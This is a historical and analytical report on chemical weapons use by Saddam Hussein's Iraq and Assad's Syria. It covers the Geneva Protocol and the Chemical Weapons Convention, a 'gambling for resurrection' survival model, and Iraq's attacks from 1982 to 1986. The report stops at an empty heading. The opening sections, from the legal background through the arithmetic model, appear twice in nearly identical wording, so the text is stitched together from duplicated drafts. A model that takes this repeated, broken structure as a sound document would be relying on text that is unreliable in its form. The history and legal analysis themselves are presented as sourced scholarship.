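# Chemical weapons use by regimes fighting for survival: Iraq, Syria and the limits of a prohibition

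## The ban on chemical weapons and why a losing regime might break it

Chemical weapons kill or injure people by poisoning them. Governments agreed in a 1925 treaty not to use them in war, and a second treaty, in force since 1997, also bans making and holding them. Most armies have kept to these rules most of the time, but Iraq and Syria did not. Under Saddam Hussein, Iraqi forces used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the war of 1980–1988 and against Iraq's own Kurdish population. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syrian government forces used them in the civil war that began in 2011.

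Both regimes had reason, at various moments, to think they might fall. A government that expects to lose everything has little left to fear from breaking a rule, which probably explains part of their decision to use chemical weapons. It is unclear how much it explains, because some governments have been defeated with chemical weapons still in their stores, and others have gassed people who were no danger to them. The question has some relevance outside chemical warfare, since it concerns how well a rule can restrain an actor who has both the means and a strong motive to break it. People face a version of that problem when they decide how much authority to give AI systems whose aims they cannot verify.

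The chemical weapons prohibition consists of a legal ban and a shared belief that using these weapons is unacceptable. Some scholars call this belief a taboo, though they disagree about where it came from.

### What the weapons do

Three kinds of agent matter for Iraq and Syria. Mustard, a blister agent, burns the people it touches. Nerve agents, of which sarin is the best known, act fast and stop the nerves from controlling the body. UNDRR's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a hazard profile from the United Nations disaster-risk office, lists seizures, paralysis of the muscles (including the heart) and death among their effects. Chlorine attacks the lungs and irritates the eyes and throat. At high concentrations, the lungs fill with fluid until the victim dies from lack of oxygen.

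Chemical weapons can keep people out of an area as well as kill them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that some agents stay on surfaces for hours or days. People without protective gear then cannot safely cross the ground. Fear of the weapons can also keep people away. A government running short of soldiers might value this effect more than one with soldiers to spare.

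### A promise not to use them first

States signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it took effect in February 1928. It bans the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) explains why. The delegates had met to regulate the arms trade, and the United States proposed restricting trade in poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them unable to respond in kind to a neighbour that could make its own. Nobody had a good way to tell military chemicals from commercial ones, and the conference had no mandate to disarm anyone, so the delegates could agree only on a promise not to use chemical weapons.

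Soldiers doubted even that. In 1920 a commission of military officers at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, judged gas cruel, but no crueller than certain other methods if armies used it only on combatants. The officers thought that using it against civilians would be "barbarous and inexcusable". The part of the prohibition that rested on belief was therefore weaker for attacks on soldiers than for attacks on civilians from early on, at least among the people who would have to give the orders.

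The promise was conditional, because the parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders concludes from those words that the Protocol works like a contract, so if one side breaks it with a chemical attack, the other may respond with a chemical attack. Zanders also concludes that it does not restrain a government whose enemy is outside the treaty, whether a state that never signed, a colony or an insurgent group.

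The list of parties that accompanies ProCon's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) includes 37 states that joined with a reservation keeping some right to retaliate. Iraq, which joined in 1931, is one of them. It was bound only towards other parties, and its obligations lapsed towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. Iran had joined in 1929 without reservations. Syria joined in 1968, and its only reservation concerned Israel, with which it refused to enter treaty relations.

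The law was fairly clear in the Iran–Iraq War. Both states were parties to the Geneva Protocol, and Iraq's reservation allowed it to use chemical weapons only if Iran or an Iranian ally had already done so. Iraq therefore broke the law if it used them first, though building up a stockpile broke no rule.

### The dispute over civil wars

The law protected Iraqi Kurds, and later Syrians in opposition areas, much less clearly. A treaty between states does not on its face govern what a state does to its own rebels. The alternative is customary international law, rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it. Lawyers have argued for years over whether custom bans chemical weapons in civil wars.

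The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the ban on chemical weapons binds all states and all armed groups, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The ICRC's *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* bases this view on Rule 74 of the organisation's study of customary law. An appeals chamber of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had reached the same view in 1995. Lorenzat (2018), in *The Current State of Customary International Law with regard to the Use of Chemical Weapons*, is sceptical of how both reached it. The tribunal spent five paragraphs on the question and, in her view, gave too little evidence. Critics of the ICRC study complain that it applies rules from wars between states to civil wars without showing that states accept this. Some of the evidence behind Rule 74 is also hard to check. One item records that a state condemned another state's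 use of chemical weapons, but names neither the states nor the conflict.

A deeper difficulty in proving a ban of this sort is that the main evidence, states not using the weapon, can have many explanations. A state may think use is unlawful, but it may also have no such weapons, no need for them, or a tactical or political reason not to use them.

No treaty ban clearly applied when rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. Lorenzat points out that Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention or the International Criminal Court, that the Geneva Protocol covered wars between states, and that the article of the Geneva Conventions on civil wars does not mention weapons. Yet the next month, the Security Council unanimously passed a resolution that recalled Syria's accession to the Protocol. She reads this as a hint that states had come to think the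 Protocol's ban applied to civil wars too.

The gap in the treaty mattered mostly because a vague rule makes it easier for outside governments to do nothing, and a ruler weighing an attack can take that into account. Hardly anyone in 1988 or 2013 used the treaty's silence to defend gassing civilians.

### The Convention closes most of the gaps

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. Each party separately promises "never under any circumstances" to use them, so an enemy's violation no longer releases a party from its promise. The convention permits no reservations, and most states that had attached reservations to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn them, as they would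 contradict the convention.

The Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use. A country may therefore keep chlorine for ordinary civilian purposes, but a party that uses it to poison people violates the treaty just as it would with sarin.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist when Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s. Syria joined it only in 2013, after the Ghouta attack. Syria's later attacks therefore broke a stricter rule than its earlier ones, and comparing them helps test how much the strictness of the law matters.

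### What counts as existential pressure

"The regime was desperate" is easy to say after the fact about any government that did something terrible. To be worth testing, the claim needs a definition that does not depend on what the regime then did. Existential pressure here means a military situation in which the rulers have good reason to expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, if nothing changes. An outside observer could look for four signs of it:

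- The regime has lost towns or provinces that it recently held, and is still losing them.
- Enemy forces threaten the capital or the main supply line.
- The army is breaking: units surrender or desert, or the government cannot replace its losses.
- No outside power looks willing and able to rescue it.

Pressure is high when at least three of these conditions hold, including the threat to the capital or the supply line. It is low when none holds, or when only one does and it is not that threat. All other cases are medium. The cut-offs are rough, and two careful people could still disagree about whether an army is breaking or just tired.

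The rating of a regime's desperation has to apply to a specific date and rest on what the rulers could have known then, since a war that looks safely won in hindsight may have looked lost at the time. It also has to describe the regime's position rather than one stretch of front, because a division can face annihilation while the president feels secure. The chemical attack itself cannot count as evidence of desperation, because then every attack would confirm the theory.

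The signs don't show whether a ruler fears a coup more than the enemy army, or whether he is badly misinformed about the front because his generals are afraid to tell him the truth.

### Why losing might change the decision

Political scientists say a leader is "gambling for resurrection" when he takes a risk that is bad on average but gives him a chance of survival he would otherwise lack. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner. It will probably concede more often than it scores, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A ruler who expects to be dead or in exile by the end of the year may likewise think the penalties for a war crime would leave him no worse off, because they fall on a country he does not expect to be running.

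The following example, invented for this report, uses simple arithmetic to make the idea more exact. Its numbers do not describe any real leader.

Suppose a leader who obeys the ban survives with probability *s*. Using chemical weapons helps him on the battlefield and adds *g* to that chance. It also exposes him to punishment, such as a foreign intervention, which removes him with probability *r*. To survive he must now get through both the war and the punishment, and his chance of doing so is (*s* + *g*)(1 − *r*). If he cares only about survival, he uses the weapon when

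(*s* + *g*)(1 − *r*) > *s*,

which rearranges to

*r* < *g* / (*s* + *g*).

The right-hand side is the largest risk of punishment that he will accept. With *g* fixed at 0.05, so that the weapon is worth five percentage points of survival, it moves like this:

| Chance of survival if he obeys (*s*) | Largest risk of punishment he accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 5% |
| 0.5 | about 9% |
| 0.2 | 20% |
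| 0.05 | 50% |

A 10% risk of removal deters the leader in the first row, whose chance of survival would fall from 90% to 85.5% if he used the weapon, but not the leader in the third row, whose chance would rise from 20% to 22.5%. The threat and the weapon's military value are the same in both cases, but a leader who is already likely to fall has less chance of survival to lose.

The formula also shows that desperation alone is not enough to make a leader use chemical weapons. If the weapon is nearly useless, with *g* at 0.005, a leader with a 20% chance of survival accepts a risk of only about 2.4%, which is less than the secure leader accepts for a weapon that works. An enemy who can retaliate in kind might make the weapon nearly useless by cancelling most of the gain. Desperation is also not necessary when *r* is close to zero, because any gain is then enough. A ruler in no danger may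 use chemical weapons because they are convenient and nobody will stop him. I expect impunity to be the main rival to the survival explanation, and the two can be hard to tell apart when a regime is both frightened and unpunished.

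## The ban on chemical weapons and why a losing regime might break it

Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals that armed forces use to kill or injure people by poisoning them. Governments agreed in 1925 not to use them in war, and a second treaty, in force since 1997, also bans making and holding them. Most armies have kept to these rules most of the time, but Iraqi forces under Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the war of 1980–1988 and against Iraq's own Kurdish population. Syrian government forces under Bashar al-Assad used them in the civil war that began in 2011.

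The Iraqi and Syrian regimes both had reason, at various moments, to think they might fall. A government that expects to lose everything has little left to fear from breaking a rule. This probably explains some of their chemical weapons use, but it is unclear how much. Some governments have been defeated with chemical weapons still in their stores, and others have gassed people who were no danger to them. The question also has some bearing outside chemical warfare, because it concerns what a rule can do against an actor with the means and a strong motive to break it. People face a version of that problem when they decide how much authority to give AI systems whose aims they cannot verify.

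The prohibition on chemical weapons consists of a legal ban and a shared belief that using them is unacceptable. Some scholars call this prohibition a taboo.

### What the weapons do

Three kinds of agent matter for Iraq and Syria. Mustard, a blister agent, burns the people it touches. Nerve agents, the best known of which is sarin, act fast and stop the nerves from controlling the body. UNDRR's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a hazard profile from the United Nations disaster-risk office, lists seizures, paralysis of the muscles (including the heart) and death among their effects. Chlorine, a choking agent, irritates the nose and throat and makes the lungs fill with fluid, so that victims, in UNDRR's description, more or less drown.

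Chemical weapons can keep people out of an area as well as kill them. Some agents stay on surfaces for hours or days, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *What is a chemical weapon?*, and people without protective gear cannot safely cross the ground during that time. Fear also helps keep people away. A government that is running short of soldiers might value this effect more than one with soldiers to spare.

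### A promise about use

States signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it took effect in February 1928. Barely a page long, it bans the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) explains why. The delegates had gathered to regulate the arms trade, and the United States proposed restricting trade in poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them unable to respond to a neighbour that could make its own. Nobody had a good way to tell a military chemical from a commercial one, and the conference had no mandate to disarm anyone. The delegates could agree only on a promise not to use the weapons.

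In 1920 a commission of military officers at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, judged gas cruel, but no crueller than certain other methods so long as armies used it only on combatants. The officers thought that using it against civilians would be "barbarous and inexcusable". So from early on, the belief that using gas was wrong was weaker when the targets were soldiers than when they were civilians, at least among the people who would have to give the orders.

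The promise was conditional, because the parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders concludes from this wording that the Protocol works like a contract, so a party attacked with chemical weapons may retaliate with them. On this reading, the Protocol also does not restrain a government whose enemy is outside the treaty, whether that enemy is a state that never signed, a colony or an insurgent group.

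Many governments stated this explicitly when they joined. The list of parties that accompanies ProCon's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) shows 37 states with a reservation that keeps some right to retaliate. Iraq joined in 1931 with such a reservation. Its obligations applied only towards other parties, and they lapsed towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. Iran had joined in 1929 without reservations. Syria joined in 1968, and its only reservation concerned Israel, with which it refused to enter treaty relations.

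These rules apply fairly clearly to the Iran–Iraq War. Both states were parties to the Protocol, so Iraq broke the law if it used chemical weapons first. Its reservation would have protected it only if Iran or an Iranian ally had already used them. The Protocol did not prohibit stockpiling.

### The dispute over civil wars

The law protecting Iraqi Kurds, and later Syrians in opposition areas, was much less clear. A treaty between states does not on its face govern what a state does to its own rebels. The alternative is customary international law, the rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it. Lawyers have argued for years over whether customary law bans chemical weapons in civil wars.

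The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the ban on using chemical weapons binds all states and all armed groups, in civil wars as well as wars between states. ICRC's *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* bases this position on Rule 74 of the organisation's own study of customary law. An appeals chamber of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had reached the same view in 1995. Lorenzat (2018), in *The Current State of Customary International Law with regard to the Use of Chemical Weapons*, is sceptical of how both reached this conclusion. The tribunal spent five paragraphs on the question, and she considers its evidence insufficient. Critics of the ICRC study complain that it applies rules for wars between states to civil wars without showing that states accept this. Some of the evidence behind Rule 74 is also hard to check; one item records only that in 1980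 an unnamed state condemned another unnamed state's use of chemical weapons.

A ban of this sort is hard to prove because much of the evidence for it is that states do not use the weapon. A state may refrain because it thinks use is unlawful, but it may also have no such weapons, no need for them, or a tactical or political reason not to use them.

When Syrians died from sarin in the Ghouta area of Damascus in August 2013, no treaty ban clearly applied. Lorenzat notes that Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and was not a member of the International Criminal Court, that the Geneva Protocol covered wars between states, and that the article of the Geneva Conventions on civil wars does not mention weapons. Yet the Security Council recalled Syria's accession to the Protocol in the resolution it passed unanimously the next month. She reads this as a hint that states had come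 to think the Protocol's ban also applied to civil wars.

The gap probably mattered less as a legal defence than for its effect on outside governments. A vague rule makes it easier for them to do nothing, and a ruler weighing an attack can take that into account.

### The Convention closes most of the gaps

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use them, so an enemy's violation no longer releases it from this obligation. The ICRC notes that the convention permits no reservations. Most parties that had attached reservations to the Geneva Protocol have withdrawn them, as those reservations would contradict the convention.

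Under the Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use. Chlorine has ordinary civilian uses, so no inspector could sensibly demand that a country give it up, but a party that uses it to poison people in a war violates the treaty just as it would with sarin.

Iraq faced none of this in the 1980s because the Convention did not yet exist. Syria joined only in 2013, after the Ghouta attack. Its later attacks therefore broke a stricter rule than its earlier ones, and comparing the two helps test how much the strictness of the law matters.

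### What counts as existential pressure

"The regime was desperate" is easy to say after the fact about any government that did something terrible. To be worth testing, the claim needs a definition that does not depend on what the regime then did. Existential pressure here means a military situation in which the rulers have good reason to expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, if nothing changes. An outside observer could look for four signs of it:

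- The regime has lost towns or provinces that it recently held, and is still losing them.
- Enemy forces threaten the capital or the main supply line.
- The army is breaking: units surrender or desert, or the government cannot replace its losses.
- No outside power looks willing and able to rescue it.

Pressure is high when at least three of these conditions hold, including the threat to the capital or the supply line. It is low when none holds, or when only one does and it isn't that threat. All other cases are medium. The cut-offs are rough, and two careful people could still disagree about whether an army is breaking or just tired.

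The rating has to apply to a specific date and rest on what the rulers could have known then, since a war that looks safe in hindsight may have looked lost at the time. It also has to describe the regime's position rather than one stretch of front, because a division can face annihilation while the president feels secure. The chemical attack itself cannot count as evidence of desperation, because then every attack would appear to confirm the theory.

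The signs are incomplete. A ruler may fear a coup more than the enemy army, or may misjudge the situation at the front because his generals are afraid to tell him the truth.

### Why losing might change the decision

Political scientists say a leader is "gambling for resurrection" when he takes a risk that is bad on average because it gives him a chance of survival. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner for the same reason. It will probably concede more often than it scores, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A ruler who expects to be dead or in exile by the end of the year may see the penalties for a war crime the same way, because much of the harm from them falls on a country he does not expect to be running.

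Some simple arithmetic makes the idea more exact. The example below was invented for this report, and its numbers don't describe any real leader.

Suppose a leader who obeys the ban survives with probability *s*. Using chemical weapons helps him on the battlefield and adds *g* to that chance. It also exposes him to punishment, such as a foreign intervention, which removes him with probability *r*. To survive he must now get through both the war and the punishment, and his chance of doing so is (*s* + *g*)(1 − *r*). If he cares only about survival, he uses the weapon when

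(*s* + *g*)(1 − *r*) > *s*,

which rearranges to

*r* < *g* / (*s* + *g*).

The right-hand side is the ceiling on the risk of punishment that he will accept. With *g* at 0.05, so that the weapon is worth five percentage points of survival, it moves like this:

| Chance of survival if he obeys (*s*) | Risk of punishment he accepts, up to |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 5% |
| 0.5 | about 9% |
| 0.2 | 20% |
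| 0.05 | 50% |

A 10% risk of removal deters the leader in the first row, whose chance of survival would drop from 90% to 85.5% if he used the weapon. It does not deter the leader in the third row, whose chance would rise from 20% to 22.5%. The threat and the weapon's military value are the same in both cases, but the punishment reduces a leader's chance of survival by less when he is already likely to fall.

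The formula also implies that desperation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a leader to use chemical weapons. If the weapon is nearly useless, with *g* at 0.005, a leader with a 20% chance of survival accepts a risk of only about 2.4%, which is less than the secure leader accepts for a weapon that works. An enemy who can retaliate in kind might have this effect by cancelling most of the gain. When *r* is close to zero, even a tiny gain is enough, so a ruler in no danger may use chemical weapons because they are convenient and nobody will stop him. This is the main rival to the survival explanation, and the two are hard to tell apart when a regime is both frightened and unpunished.

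The arithmetic leaves out the conscience of the leader and of the officers who would have to carry out the order. It also leaves out penalties short of removal, such as sanctions or the loss of an ally's aid, which may matter a great deal to a ruler who expects to stay. It treats *g* and *r* as known, but the leader is guessing at both. He may overrate the weapon, or wrongly expect to escape attribution, an official finding of who carried out the attack. *r* may also rise as he loses strength, because a weaker regime is easier to topple.

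### Three predictions

If a regime uses chemical weapons to survive, and *g* and *r* stay roughly constant, its first chemical attack should come when the threat to its survival is greatest. A first attack during a quiet period, or well after the worst has passed, would count against this explanation and suggest that something else determined the timing, perhaps when the weapons became available.

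Chemical weapons use should also fall when pressure on the regime eases. A regime that has won back its territory or found a powerful ally has more to lose, so it should be more careful. If it keeps using them, the more likely reason is that earlier attacks had few consequences for it.

The theory's most demanding prediction is that regimes under equal pressure behave alike if they have the weapons. A regime that faces ruin with a full stockpile and does not use it is evidence against the theory. A defender could reply that the enemy was able to retaliate or that the weapon would not have helped. Either might be true, but the reply needs separate evidence of what the rulers believed at the time, because anyone who can adjust *g* and *r* after the event can explain every outcome. Crediting the prohibition for a regime's restraint requires such evidence too, because non-use alone does not show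 why a government held back, a problem lawyers also face when they look for a customary rule.

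## Iraq against the Iranian invasion, 1982–1986

Saddam Hussein's government was in serious danger in the early summer of 1982. Iran had just driven his army out of most of the Iranian territory it had seized, and was about to attack towards Basra, the main city of southern Iraq. Yet Iraq's first well-documented mustard attacks came a year later, in the northern mountains. The delay counts against the view that Iraq turned to chemical weapons as a last resort, but the weapons may not have been ready in 1982, so it matters when Iraq began work on them.

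### A programme older than the crisis

The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who reported to the Director of Central Intelligence on the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, traces Iraq's interest in chemical weapons to the early 1960s. The army formed a Chemical Corps in 1964. In 1971 some of its officers got permission to make small amounts of chemical agent in a laboratory near Baghdad. They had failed by 1974, and the intelligence service took over the work, using an academic research foundation as cover. By then the government saw threats from both Iran and Israel. The foundation also did badly, and Iraq later declared that it had closed the foundation for failure, mismanagement and fraud.

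War with Iran revived the effort. Saddam invaded in September 1980 and expected to win in five days, according to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*, an article that draws on captured Iraqi files. He did not, and on 8 June 1981 the Ministry of Defence launched Project 922, an industrial-scale programme. Iraqi troops still held Khorramshahr, the one major Iranian city they ever took, and Iran's invasion of Iraq was more than a year away. Existential pressure was low at that point, so it cannot explain why Iraq built the weapons. The stalled war and Iraq's older fears about its neighbours explain it better. Iraq made its first substantial quantities of mustard in 1981 and 1982.

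Iraq had been trying to make chemical weapons for a decade and already had mustard when Iran invaded. Iran's experience suggests how much this early start mattered, because a government that begins work only in an emergency may not have weapons until the emergency is over. American diplomatic records and Iraqi intelligence records both date the start of Iran's programme to 1983, and Iran later declared that it had produced mustard only in 1987 and 1988.

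### High pressure and tear gas, 1982

CSIS's *Phase Three*, part of the Washington think tank's military history of the war, relies heavily on interviews with Iraqi and Iranian officers. It describes an Iraqi army in bad shape by June 1982. Iran had broken through the Iraqi lines in Khuzestan, the oil province Saddam had invaded, and shattered some of his best regular units. The Iraqi air force had not decided a single battle. Oil income had fallen from $26.1 billion in 1980 to $10.4 billion in 1981, and there were minor signs of unrest in the Shi'ite cities of the south. That month Saddam announced that he was withdrawing from Iran and called for a ceasefire. Iran's leaders refused and made his removal a condition of peace.

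On the night of 13–14 July, four Iranian divisions attacked near Basra to cut the roads running north from the city. By then, three of the four signs of existential pressure were present. Iraq had been losing territory for months, part of its army had broken, and the enemy was threatening the southern front's main supply line. The fourth sign, the absence of a foreign rescuer, is harder to judge. Iraq was still buying arms abroad, but the Soviet Union did not begin filling all of Iraq's back orders until September. Even without the fourth sign, the pressure was high. The main reservation is that most of the lost territory was Iranian, and a ruler can survive losing conquered land more easily than losing part of his own country.

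Iran attacked three times in three weeks. Its infantry got through the screening positions at the border, then ran into the main defence line, where Iraqi tanks closed in on the flanks. By early August Iran had lost 20–25% of its equipment, and 20,000 to 30,000 of its men had been killed or critically wounded. CSIS finds indications that Iraq fired tear gas during these battles and that the gas helped break up some of the assaults. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also dates Iraq's first chemical attacks of the war to 1982 and says they began with tear gas.

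At the worst moment of these years, the regime seems to have used tear gas, a much milder agent than the mustard gas it had already produced. It may not yet have had mustard gas in a form its troops could use, and it may not have needed it, since the conventional defence held. CSIS suggests that the success of the tear gas contributed to the later decision to use poison gas. If so, commanders may have found that decision easier because they were escalating from something that had already worked.

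Pressure on Iraq then eased to medium over the winter. Iran could still threaten the capital or the supply line, but the Iraqi army had recovered and foreign help was growing, with France sending Iraq nearly 40% of its arms exports in 1982. In October, 40,000 Iranian troops attacked towards Mandali, about 65 miles from Baghdad, and gained at most 50 square kilometres of Iraqi hills. Iraq again seems to have used gas, though CSIS does not identify it. In November Iran took about 350 square miles farther south, a little over half of it inside Iraq. The following February it sent 40,000 to 50,000 men towards the road between Basra and Baghdad, and the Iraqis stopped them at the main line with artillery, aircraft and armoured counterattacks. CSIS reports no use of gas in that battle, though the road was as important as anything Iraq had to defend.

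### Mustard in the mountains, 1983

On 23 July 1983, about two Iranian divisions and Kurdish fighters hostile to Baghdad attacked near Haj Omran, in Iraq's far north. Iraq seems to have used mustard against some of the Kurds. If so, some of the first people it attacked with mustard were probably its own citizens, whom the Geneva Protocol protected much less clearly than it protected Iranian soldiers. The chemical attack helped Iraq little. Iran advanced about ten miles and captured the Haj Omran garrison and 43 Kurdish villages. The Special Advisor to the DCI dates the chemical attack to August and puts Iranian and Kurdish casualties together at fewer than 100.

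A second offensive began on 30 July in the central sector, for the heights above the border town of Mehran. Some reports say Iraq also used mustard there, and a French source says the first attempts failed. Iran took more than 100 square kilometres. The third battle, around the northern town of Panjwin in October and November, was larger. Iran took between 130 and 200 square kilometres but failed to capture the town, and CSIS considers it fairly clear that mustard helped defeat some of the assaults. The Special Advisor gives a figure of 3,000 chemical casualties at Panjwin.

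None of these places was vital. CSIS describes the territory lost at Haj Omran as "not of great significance". Iraq was losing ground in the hills, which counts as the first sign of existential pressure, but no enemy force was near Baghdad or the Basra road. Nor was the army collapsing. Iraq had between 475,000 and 575,000 men under arms, near parity with Iran, and around 2,500 working tanks against Iran's 700 to 1,000. Its foreign suppliers were sending more each year. By the definition used here, pressure on the regime in the summer of 1983 was low.

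This counts against the last-resort account, at least in its simple form. If Iraq had been saving mustard for the moment when the regime was about to fall, it would hardly have started with a minor front in a year when its position was improving. Three other explanations fit the place and date better, and all of them could be true without the regime being desperate. Iraq's southern defences depended on open ground where massed artillery and aircraft could catch advancing infantry, but attackers in the northern mountains had cover, so gas may have been a substitute where the usual defence worked badly. The north was also a convenient place to try out a new weapon, since a failure there would do little damage. The timing also fits supply, because Iraq was building up its main chemical plant in 1982 and 1983.

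Iraqi officers may have seen the north as more than a secondary front, however. By the end of the Panjwin fighting, Iranian forces were 120–130 kilometres from the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to Turkey, when Iraq had few other ways to export it. *Saddam's War* (Woods, Murray and colleagues, 2009), a set of interviews with the Republican Guard general Ra'ad Hamdani, lists "threats to the dams and Baghdad" as a topic alongside the Haj Omran offensive, which suggests that at least one Iraqi commander connected the mountain front with the safety of the capital.

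The four signs identify a regime that is collapsing, so they may also miss a slower kind of danger. In 1983 Iran meant to wear Iraq down over years. It had declared that the war would end with Saddam's removal, and it was spreading its attacks along the front to overstretch Iraqi manpower. Saddam could reasonably have thought that he was safe that year but would fall within five. But Iran's intention to remove him did not necessarily mean that it was close to doing so. If the intention alone counts as existential pressure, Iraq was under it from the summer of 1982 until the war ended, and the theory would predict chemical attacks at any time in those six years, which is too broad a prediction to test.

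### The marshes and the first nerve agent, 1984

Early in 1984 Iran massed between 250,000 and 350,000 men on the southern front. Its main attack, on 22 February, came by boat through the Hawizeh marshes, which Iraq had defended lightly because it did not expect an offensive there. Iran aimed to cut the Basra–Baghdad road, and a few of its soldiers may have reached it. The attackers had little artillery and few anti-tank weapons, and by 25 February Iraqi counterattacks had overrun much of the bridgehead. On 29 February more than 20,000 Iranians crossed open ground in daylight against a prepared position. Iraqi guns killed them in great numbers, and mustard gas seems to have caused several thousand more casualties.

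Iran's one success was capturing the Majnoon Islands, a network of sand mounds around an oilfield that by some estimates held up to a fifth of Iraq's reserves. Iraq had left the islands almost undefended. It counterattacked on 6 March and used mustard gas extensively, but recovered only the southern island.

In March Iraq became the first country to use a nerve agent, tabun, on the battlefield. United Nations specialists who visited Iran that month found evidence of both agents. CSIS thinks Iraq may have first tried tabun in the fight for Majnoon, while the Special Advisor lists a tabun attack near Basra in March with between 50 and 100 casualties. In either case, Iraq used it after the most dangerous days of the offensive, since by 6 March it had secured the road and was trying to retake its oilfield.

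Iraq was under medium pressure in late February. Iran had taken villages and threatened the supply line, but the Iraqi army counterattacked within days and Iraq's backers continued to support it. Iraq's public warning that month does not sound like that of an exhausted government. In a press release reproduced by the Wilson Center, Iraq told the invaders that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide capable of annihilating it", and added that it had this insecticide and that the number of insects would make no difference.

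The warning is useful evidence because Iraq issued it at the time, so it was not shaped by hindsight. It was about the number of Iranian troops. Iraq seems to have hoped that the threat itself would keep some Iranians at home. It cannot have been very worried about who else read the warning, since a government that expected heavy punishment for using a banned weapon would have little reason to advertise it.

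### The loss of Faw, 1986

Iran attacked through the marshes again in March 1985 with about 60,000 men, but the offensive was inconclusive. Iraq used mustard and tabun, causing some 3,000 Iranian casualties by the Special Advisor's count.

On 9 February 1986 Iranian troops attacked farther south, crossing the Shatt al-Arab, the river on the border, and capturing the disused oil port of Faw. The Library of Congress's Country Studies calls the operation a logistical feat and puts the force at 30,000 men, who dug in quickly. Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, dates the capture to 10 March. The February date is more likely, since the Special Advisor reports that Iraq used chemical weapons at Faw in February.

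Losing Faw hurt Iraq more than losing marshes or mountains. Iranian planners had considered the operation two years earlier as a way to reach the naval port of Umm Qasr and cut Iraq off from Kuwait, which might have forced the Gulf monarchies to stop supporting Baghdad. Saddam vowed to eliminate the bridgehead "at all costs". Pressure was probably higher than at any time since July 1982, but it was still medium under the definition used here, because the army was not collapsing and Iraq's backers had not abandoned it. Iraq responded with mustard and tabun on a larger scale than ever before. The Special Advisor puts Iranian casualties at 8,000 to 10,000, about three times the figure for any earlier battle.

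Asadzade argues from this sort of evidence that Iraq used more chemical weapons, and more lethal ones, as its position grew worse. This is roughly right for 1983 to 1986, but it only weakly supports the survival explanation, because Iraq's output was growing over the same years. The Special Advisor notes in passing that Iraq used agent during the war as fast as it could produce it. If that is true, the amount Iraq used mostly reflects how much it could make. Tabun, for example, appeared on the battlefield in 1984, the year Iraq began making it by the ton.

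### Who decided, and why

No witness quoted in these sources describes the decision to begin. Some of the generals whom American researchers interviewed after 2003 were plainly protecting themselves. Aladdin Hussein Makki Khamas, who had commanded artillery, said he knew nothing about chemical weapons and suggested that the air force might have used them. Alwan Hassoun Alwan al-Abousi of the air force suggested the artillery had, and denied that his own service ever did, even when the interviewers showed him Iraqi documents proving otherwise. Nizar al-Khazraji, a former army chief of staff who had defected to the opposition, was more candid with a Lebanese journalist. He believed that Iraq had been the first to use chemical weapons, though he dated their first use to 1984, a year too late.

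The order very probably came from the top all the same. Iraqi field commanders referred difficult decisions to Baghdad, a habit that foreign analysts blamed for much of the army's poor performance. In the summer of 1983, Iraqi forces reportedly used mustard on the fronts of two different corps, at Haj Omran and Mehran, within about two weeks, which would be a strange coincidence if local officers were acting on their own. Nobody in Saddam's regime could safely have taken such a step without him. This is an inference from how the regime worked, and it leaves open who proposed the idea and whether anyone argued against it.

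*Country Studies* gives the most direct statement about motive. It says that the Iraqis killed 40,000 Iranians and lost 9,000 of their own men in four weeks of February and March 1984, and that the Iraqi command considered even this ratio unacceptable and ordered the use of chemical weapons in February. The sequence cannot be quite right, because the order came before the four weeks had ended, and Iraq had already used mustard gas the year before. Perhaps the order extended to the main front a practice that had begun in the north. The motive is still plausible, because Iraq had nearly as many soldiers as Iran in 1983 but a much smaller population to replace them from, and Iran was counting on Baghdad's political sensitivity to casualties. Gas offered Iraq a way to kill or stop Iranian infantry while losing fewer of its own soldiers. A regime could want that for the sake of its long-term survival,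 or simply because any army prefers to lose fewer men.

Iraqi leaders gave a different reason, claiming that Iran had used chemical weapons first. Saddam told visiting American senators in April 1990 that Iraq had thought of producing them against Iran only after an Iranian chemical attack at Khorramshahr. The claim had legal value because of Iraq's reservation to the Geneva Protocol, but Iraq's own files contradict it. Before April 1987 its military intelligence directorate recorded four Iranian uses of gas, all of them tear gas and the earliest in 1983. The Iraqi laboratory dates from 1971 in any case.

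### How many people the attacks harmed

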